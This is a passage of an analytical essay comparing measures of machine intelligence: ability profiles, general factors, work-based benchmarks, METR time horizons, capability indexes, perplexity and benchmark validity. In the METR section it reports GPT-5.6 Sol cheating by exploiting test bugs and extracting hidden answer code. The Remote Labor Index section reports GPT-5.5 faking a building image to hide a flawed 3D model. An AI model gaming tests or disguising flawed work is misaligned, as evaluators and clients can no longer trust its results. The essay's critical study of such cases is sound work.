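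The human standard is the weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report giving the tasks to a sample of well-educated adults, so nobody knows what such people would score. The examples include questions on the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, as well as a calculus problem. Plenty of well-educated adults would fail all three. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that scoring 100 per cent means mastering everything in the test, and that a college degree isn't enough for that. The threshold is therefore higher than the definition requires, and a machine could match a well-educated adult while scoring well below 100 per cent.

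The scores are also old for this field. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relied on their published scores. GPT-5's scores are therefore poor evidence about Astra or any other 2026 model.

### How to add up ten abilities

GPT-5's total of 57 per cent is the arithmetic mean of its ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a total could mislead, since a system with 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a single number but averages the scores differently, because the arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another.

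The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. One zero makes the whole product zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 0. Both are cases of a more general formula, in which s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores as percentages:

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, is the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest of the ten scores as p falls further. So the lower p is, the less a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Fourati calculates M(p) for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. For GPT-5, M(p) is 0 at p = −1, is still very low when p is slightly negative, and climbs steeply to 50 at p = 0.5 and 58 at p = 1. The average is 24 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-4.

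The curve ends at 58 because Fourati used the first version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had one more point. The same calculation on the corrected scores gives about 23. Fourati also replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, so the published table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent when the true value is 0. With a true zero, the coherence-based measure for the corrected scores falls to about 22.

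The next table uses the corrected row with a true zero to show what each method assumes, and what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed. Fourati also tries this change and notes that the measure rises substantially.

| Method | GPT-5 (%) | With storage at 3 (%) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 60 | A point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else |
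| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 | Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 49 | The lowest scores matter most, and nothing makes up for a zero |
| Lowest score | 0 | 30 | Nothing makes up for anything |
| Coherence-based measure | 22 | 54 | A blend of the first three |

Fourati is right that the arithmetic mean lets strong abilities offset weak ones too easily. Abilities depend on one another, and a system that can't remember yesterday's instructions won't make up for it by being better at calculus. But the coherence-based measure is also flawed, because a small improvement in one ability more than doubles GPT-5's result. That result therefore depends almost entirely on whether a grader scores the ability at zero or slightly above it.

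A harder test is a well-educated adult who is profoundly deaf and gets full marks for everything except auditory processing, where she gets zero. Her arithmetic mean is 90 per cent, her geometric mean is 0, and her coherence-based score is less than 40 per cent, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Fourati could answer that hearing isn't an essential ability and should be removed from the list. That seems right, but then the measure works only once someone has decided which abilities are essential, and CHC theory doesn't specify which ones are.

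The result also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each of the ten abilities, GPT-5's auditory score drops from 60 per cent to almost zero, because it scored zero on rhythm and on judging music. If abilities are divided finely enough, nearly everyone will score zero on at least one.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10 and 18 per cent in two configurations. This support is weak because the measure and ARC-AGI-2 use different scales, and the best models have since passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

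### DeepMind's profile

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't combine abilities into a single score, which avoids the problem of how to add them up. Their March 2026 framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the basic ones. The framework leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it separately.

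Testers first give the system many private tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and checked by an outside party. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score.

This repairs the main fault of the AGI Score, because the human standard now comes from people's actual performance. The two frameworks also treat memory differently. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and search tools as ways of hiding a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues say they are agnostic about how a system's memory works and ask only how well it keeps track of information. A system that kept good notes and consulted them reliably might therefore do well on DeepMind's test of memory.

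Burnell and colleagues don't name a profile that would count as AGI, but they discuss some candidates. They say a system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and one above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample. The second description could mislead, because few people are above the median on everything. If scores on the ten faculties followed a bell curve and each pair correlated at 0.5, only one adult in eleven would be above the median on all of them. Using this profile as the threshold for general intelligence would exclude most of the sample. People who reached the 99th percentile on all ten would be very rare.

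The profiles in DeepMind's paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to build them. *Species of Mind* (2025), a smaller project that has not been peer-reviewed, gave four chatbots and people the same tests from developmental psychology. It found a huge gap between the chatbots' verbal and mathematical abilities and their visual and spatial ones. GPT-5's profile is similarly uneven, with full marks for mathematics and 4 out of 10 for visual processing.

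### Do language models have a general factor?

Psychologists needed test scores from many people to find g. There are now enough language models to try the same analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's framework, worked on one of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). It analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, a little higher than in people. Burnell and his colleagues concluded that three factors, corresponding to comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word, described the data better than one. Together the three accounted for 82 per cent of the differences between models. The statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models. The factors also correlated with each other, so the result doesn't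 rule out a general factor above them.

Ilić and Gignac had far more models. They began with 3,862 from a public website, removed near-copies, and kept 591. Across 12 tests, they found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the differences in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. By contrast, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes models with eight separate factors. Its method, varimax rotation, keeps factors uncorrelated and tends to divide whatever the tests have in common among them, so it would be a poor way to look for a general factor.

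So models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but it is harder to say why. If someone tested children aged four to fourteen on vocabulary, arithmetic and running, all three scores would rise together, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor, but that factor would mostly reflect age. Something similar could be true of language models, which differ enormously in size and in when they were made.

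In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Kearns fits a statistical model in which size influences a system's abilities and those abilities influence its scores. The dominant factor that ordinary factor analysis finds then disappears, and the new model fits the data better. The general factor could still be real, and larger models may well have more of some general ability because they are larger. But a researcher who reports the factor as a discovery about how machine minds work may only have measured the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). The question isn't settled, because *From Benchmarks to Skills* reports that size made little difference to most of its eight factors.

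Krakauer adjusted for time instead. Across 19 models released between 2023 and 2025, one component accounted for 90 per cent of the differences in scores on five benchmarks, and for 77 per cent after he subtracted the general improvement over time. So newer models being better at everything doesn't fully explain the factor, though this adjustment doesn't remove the effect of model size.

Krakauer also claims that the factor is weakening as models specialise, but the evidence is thin. On four benchmarks, the component's share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. He acknowledges that the second figure comes from only four models. Benchmark saturation could also cause such a fall, because it leaves only small and partly random differences between models.

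His other evidence is that most of the correlations turn negative once he removes the general component. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs between abilities, but most of it follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, the leftover correlations would average about −0.25 even without trade-offs, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. His finding that competition mathematics goes with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, is more interesting because it doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

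Even a strong general factor might not measure intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai, in *Defining Intelligence*, expect current ways of training and testing AI to produce achievement or expertise instead of intelligence. Chollet similarly complains that developers can use more data to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor measures achievement or intelligence.

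### From a population to a single system

Even if researchers agreed on a general factor among language models, it would describe a population. Suppose three companies each sell a small model and a large one, and the large ones are better at everything. The six models show a strong general factor. If the companies then add a dozen specialists, some good only at programming and others only at translation, the factor shrinks, although the original six haven't changed. A system's intelligence can't depend on which other systems are on sale, so the factor isn't a component of any one system. The same reasoning applies to people. The correlations show how people differ, and they would be the same whether each person had one general capacity or thousands of overlapping processes.

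Neither the AGI Score nor DeepMind's framework uses g, so neither depends on machines having it. But both borrow from research on people the assumption that a short task can be evidence of a broad ability. People who are good at repeating a string of digits tend to be good at other things, so a psychologist can learn about more than their memory for digits from that task. A trivial program can repeat a million digits, but this isn't evidence that it can do anything else. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination one would hardly expect in a healthy adult. A machine's result on a task is therefore evidence about that task and perhaps little more, until someone shows that it predicts machines' results on other tasks.

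It isn't obvious which ability a benchmark tests. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description, such as a woman trying to wash a dog. Ilić and Gignac class it as a test of fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues (2023) classed it as a test of domain knowledge, but found that models' scores on it correlated with their scores for comprehension.

One response, roughly the one Hendrycks and colleagues take, is to test many narrow abilities directly and infer as little as possible. The profile then depends on choosing the right abilities. Burnell and colleagues say that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines will have others that people lack. They also say that researchers have yet to show how weakness in a faculty affects what a system can do in the real world. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage would be a good case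 to study, because it implies that the model should struggle with jobs that last for weeks, which researchers could test.

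## Intelligence as work done and as a product with a price

Some researchers and companies define machine intelligence by the paid work a machine can do. An employer can't tell from a profile of a machine's mental abilities whether it can do a job, and giving it the job is a more direct test. AI companies also talk about intelligence as a product they manufacture and sell, which suggests that it comes in units and has a price.

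### Definitions by work

Nils Nilsson's 1971 definition of AI referred to tasks that normally require human intelligence. His *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) proposed an "employment test", which programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson wanted researchers to build an educable system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as a new employee does, rather than write a separate program for each job. But the test doesn't require this, so a collection of narrow programs, one per occupation, would also pass.

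OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", has the same gap. As Business Standard points out, it requires autonomy as well as output, so the systems must be able to work without a person directing every action. But it doesn't explain how to count "most". Suppose we count working hours. *What work can robots do?* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that the physical tasks robots can already do, at least in limited settings, take up 34 per cent of working hours in the United States. An AI that works only through a computer can't do those tasks. To cover more than half of all hours, it would have to do at least three-quarters of the remaining work, which includes most of nursing.

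What counts as "economically valuable" also changes. Once a machine can do some work for almost nothing, that work soon sells for almost nothing, as happened with the clerks' sums. If we measure value at current prices, every job that machines take over shrinks as a share of the total, so machines could keep taking over jobs for decades without doing "most" of the valuable work. Fixing the list of jobs and their wages at some date would solve this, but the charter doesn't do so.

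OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, needed a more precise test for AGI because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its early investors, about $100 billion. This threshold is clear, but it is a poor definition of intelligence. Apple has made about that much in a single year, mostly by selling phones, and the same AI system would earn more if its competitors were worse.

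In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply. They changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so much less money depends on what "AGI" means.

### Grading the work

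*GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, measures how well AI models produce finished work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. The researchers chose 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When the test came out, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83 per cent for GPT-5.4.

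OpenAI has since made GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't check this result as they could results on the original benchmark, part of which OpenAI published.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects that someone once paid for. The projects came from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and audio production. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index excludes physical labour and anything that requires talking to the client. Each AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is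 the percentage of projects in which the AI system's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, by the standard of what a reasonable client would accept.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a highest automation rate of 2.5 per cent. By mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 attempted only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished. Its rate would still have been 14.6 per cent if it had failed all the others.

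Part of the gain came from the harness and the budget. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a loop in which a second agent inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for correction. The budget limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The median freelancer charged $200, so a project that used the full $150 would save little after paying someone to check the work.

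GPT-5.4 matched experts in 83 per cent of GDPval comparisons, but its successor, GPT-5.5, satisfied the Remote Labor Index's evaluators in only 6.3 per cent of projects. These projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, and many require 3D models, video or sound, which current systems handle badly. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. An evaluator would have noticed this only by opening the 3D model in the right software. A company could support very different claims about how much economically valuable work AI can do by choosing which of the two tests to cite.

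The scoring rule also matters. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems tasks from their workplace, the research organisation Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 per cent of the marking scheme's requirements on average, which is not the same as finishing 65 per cent of the tasks. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may be a useful draft, or it may take longer to fix than to rewrite.

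### How long a task can a system do?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 a 50 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning that o3 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human expert that long. The figure doesn't measure how long o3 took or how long it could keep working.

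METR first times people on the tasks and then, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, runs the model about eight times on each one. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for short tasks to near 0 for long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and the slope β determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and P is one half.

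Suppose the 50 per cent horizon, h, is 10 hours and β is 0.6, an illustrative value. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so e^(0.6d) = 4, where d is the number of times we must halve a 10-hour task to reach those odds. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so d is 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3. Halving a task 2.3 times divides its length by about 5, so the 80 per cent horizon is about 2 hours, a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon.

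| Human time for the task | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99 |
| 2 hours | 80 |
| 5 hours | 65 |
| 10 hours | 50 |
| 20 hours | 35 |
| 40 hours | 23 |

Whether this system can do a day's work depends on the reliability the job requires. Someone who wants a prototype and can easily spot failures may accept a 50 per cent success rate. Someone who needs 99 per cent can rely on it for tasks of about three minutes, if the curve is accurate at high reliability.

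### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task didn't allow. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
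| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | – |

The results differ so much because the longest tasks strongly affect where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of those tasks, which made the interval in the second row so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

The first rule seems best for measuring work, since an employer who asks for a program doesn't want copied answers. It is less suitable for measuring ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. METR's usual figure may therefore underestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, even if it is a fair estimate of what the model did.

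The measurements are uncertain for reasons besides cheating. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so little was left to set an upper limit. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unlike real work. METR acknowledges that all the tasks can be scored automatically, none involves coordinating with others, and very few penalize a single mistake.

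METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks with checkable answers that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

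### The same measure at work

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of AI agents on tasks given to them by the company's own researchers rose between March and October. It went from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. A system with a horizon of 40 hours and the illustrative slope of 0.6 should succeed at about 90 per cent of three-hour tasks.

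In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. A rough calculation supports the first of these claims. Placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range and fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes for March and a little over two hours for the two October figures. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks.

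At 80 per cent reliability, however, the same curves give horizons of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which agrees with Naam's finding that the 80 per cent horizon inside OpenAI has grown slowly. These numbers are only suggestive, because two points are too few to determine a curve and 16 minutes is far outside the range of the data. The mix of tasks may also have changed, as OpenAI warned, because researchers hand over harder work when the agents improve. That would make progress look slower than it was.

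An AI's success depends at least as much on the kind of task as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the software that serves models to users. 新智元 reports that on the Remote Labor Index, the time a project takes a person doesn't predict how hard it is for a machine. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) calls METR's restriction to software and research tasks an important limitation. A horizon of a working week therefore describes performance on certain kinds of programming and research, and we can't infer from it that a machine could replace an architect for a week.

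### Intelligence as a commodity

Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls data centres "AI factories" that take in electricity and produce tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". He borrowed "too cheap to meter" from Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who used it about electricity in 1954. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to eventually fall to near the cost of the electricity used to produce it.

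Huang's factories do produce tokens, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of intelligence. Tokens from different models aren't equivalent, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity does the same work whoever generates it. A small model can also fill pages with tokens that nobody wants. In one of thezvi's newsletters, the philosopher Seth Lazar compares buying AI to buying petrol at an unregulated station, where you can't tell whether a litre on the pump is a litre in your tank. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in the same newsletter, the usage limit of a $200-a-month Claude subscription was worth $11,726 at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5, but only $2,460 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2.

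A finished task is a better unit because it is what the customer wants. But tasks differ too, and deciding when one is finished often takes a skilled person. The Remote Labor Index tried using an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. Checking the deliverables required the same professional software that the AI workers couldn't use well.

### Points on an index

A composite index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch's Capabilities Index borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who took different papers. It assumes that a system's score on a benchmark depends on the system's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

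expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as METR's, with a slope, α, that varies between benchmarks. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The next table shows expected scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.2.

| System's ability | Score on benchmark of difficulty 140 (%) | Score on benchmark of difficulty 160 (%) |
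|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 88 | 12 |
| 170 | 99.8 | 88 |

Suppose one system scored 12 per cent on the easier test, another scored 88 per cent on the harder one, and neither took both. If a third system has taken both, its two scores show how far apart the tests are in difficulty, so the index can put the first system at 130 and the second at 170. The table also shows that the easier test is practically saturated for systems at 170 and above, which is why the index needs new tests.

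The point values are arbitrary, because Epoch could have chosen other values for the two models that fix the scale. As with degrees Celsius, one gap can be twice another, but a system at 160 is not twice as intelligent as one at 80. The equation also gives each system a single ability value, so the index hides uneven abilities, as the AGI Score's total does. The results also depend on which benchmarks are included. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different companies and periods, so they may not conflict.

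Anthropic also has a version of the index, which METR examined during an investigation of the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been growing about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An index is well suited to finding such a change of pace because the comparison is between two slopes on the same scale and doesn't depend on what a point means.

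The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is simpler. It averages a system's results on a chosen set of tests, nine in version 5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October 2026 with 59, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and GPT-6 Astra on 57, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Carbon came first on four of the nine tests but trailed several models on knowledge work. If the nine tests had equal weights, a nine-point gain on any one of them would make up a one-point lead, so the total is of little use to a customer who cares about one kind of work.

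The ranking also depends on how much computing a model may use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that by late November Claude Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting, but the leading models tied at 62 at the next setting down.

### Perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that involves no tasks. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and reason. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes tracking how well the base model predicts text it hasn't seen, and suggests that a measure based on this could be a "shared benchmark for general intelligence".

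To calculate perplexity, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and undo the logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

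On OpenAI's main test set, which comes from its own code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to about 0.76 for a later model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 across the three models. Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

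He also lists the measure's limits. Chain-of-thought reasoning, working through a problem step by step before answering, has improved models drastically without lowering their perplexity. No text is perfectly predictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. As models approach it, small gains may correspond to large leaps in ability. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models are nearly three years apart and almost anyone who used both would say the later one was much more capable.

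Comparing different companies' models is difficult because they divide text differently. Suppose two models each need 8 bits of information to specify the same 20-byte passage. They predict it equally well, but if one divides it into four tokens and the other into eight, the first averages 2 bits per token and the second averages 1, which makes the second look twice as good. Dividing the 8 bits by the passage's 20 bytes gives both models 0.4 bits per byte. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte in future. Microsoft could compare its own base model directly with OpenAI's, which scored 0.819, only because OpenAI had shared its test set and both companies divide text in the same way.

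Perplexity is sensible for developers to track, and it may be useful for the limits on development that Pachocki wants companies to agree on. But it is much less convincing as a measure of intelligence, because it misses the gains from reasoning.

### Has the price of intelligence fallen?

The price of tokens has certainly fallen. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the price per token had dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But buyers care about the cost of getting something done. If failed attempts are easy to spot and the system simply tries again, then on average:

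cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra cost half as much as its predecessor, and that the error rate on an internal benchmark fell from 53.6 to 16.7 per cent. If both models used the same number of tokens, the cost per correct result fell by 72 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices were only 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra's, but OpenAI says the newer model cost less than a third as much per task on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.

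*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) uses a large collection of past prices to calculate the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark. For knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the paper finds that much of the progress in benchmark scores came from using more expensive models, so the trend depends on whether we hold the task fixed or always buy the best result available. Similarly, computers of a given power became far cheaper, while many buyers kept spending about as much on each new machine.

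People who use the best models seem to be spending more. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. The rise reflects greater use as well as the cost of each job, so it doesn't show that tasks have become more expensive. But bills can grow even when prices fall, and suppliers are unlikely to stop charging by use for a product that customers use this heavily.

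For hard problems, a person may be cheaper than an AI. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI produce the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, so it would have been poor value at any token price. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

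### Does output measure intelligence?

How much work a system does and how much money it earns depend on more than the system itself. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States but are cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If robot prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. Rules and customers' preferences are also obstacles. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Claude Fable 5 lost paying users when the US government restricted access to it, though the model was no less able than before.

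Someone who defines intelligence by work can reply that governments need to know about output. A minister planning for unemployment wants to know which jobs machines will take and when, whether or not the machines understand anything. For that purpose, the Remote Labor Index is more informative than ARC-AGI-3, and adoption figures may be more informative than either.

But output is a poor guide to policy when the danger comes from what a system could do but hasn't yet done. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and exploit them largely by itself, and the company gives only a small group of vetted users access to the model's most dangerous abilities. Those abilities presumably earn little revenue, so a regulator who looked only at work done and money earned would conclude that they hardly mattered.

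## What a benchmark score does and does not show

A benchmark score records how a system did on particular questions. Concluding from the score that the system can reason, or has general intelligence, requires a further argument. Construct validity depends on how good that argument is, so the same test can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. Similarly, a temperature of 39 degrees Celsius is excellent evidence of a fever but much weaker evidence of flu.

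Suppose a system correctly answers 95 per cent of the questions in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems set out in words. To conclude that it is as good at mathematical reasoning as an educated adult, we have to assume four things:

1. The questions are a good sample of what mathematical reasoning involves.
2. The system got its score by working out the answers, and the marking was right.
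3. It would do about as well with other wording, other formats and other kinds of problem.
4. The adults in the comparison had a fair chance.

The conclusion depends on all four. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of each, and thinks they are independent, should be about 66 per cent confident that all four are true.

### Sampling an ability

The criticism of "general" benchmarks goes back to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that no fixed set of tasks can stand for general ability. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how well researchers sample more specific abilities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 522. Twenty-nine specialists read these and kept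 the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

About a fifth of the 445 papers didn't define the ability they were meant to measure, and almost half of the definitions in the others were open to dispute. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 17 per cent of the benchmarks included items drawn at random from a defined range of tasks, and 12 per cent relied entirely on data that happened to be at hand. These percentages are approximate, because two specialists who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

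Convenient data can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A system's score is therefore weak evidence of how it handles larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say are difficult for language models.

Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If a system gets 50 out of 100 questions right, its true success rate on questions of that kind could be anywhere from about 40 to 60 per cent, so a three-point lead on such a test is very weak evidence that one system is better than another.

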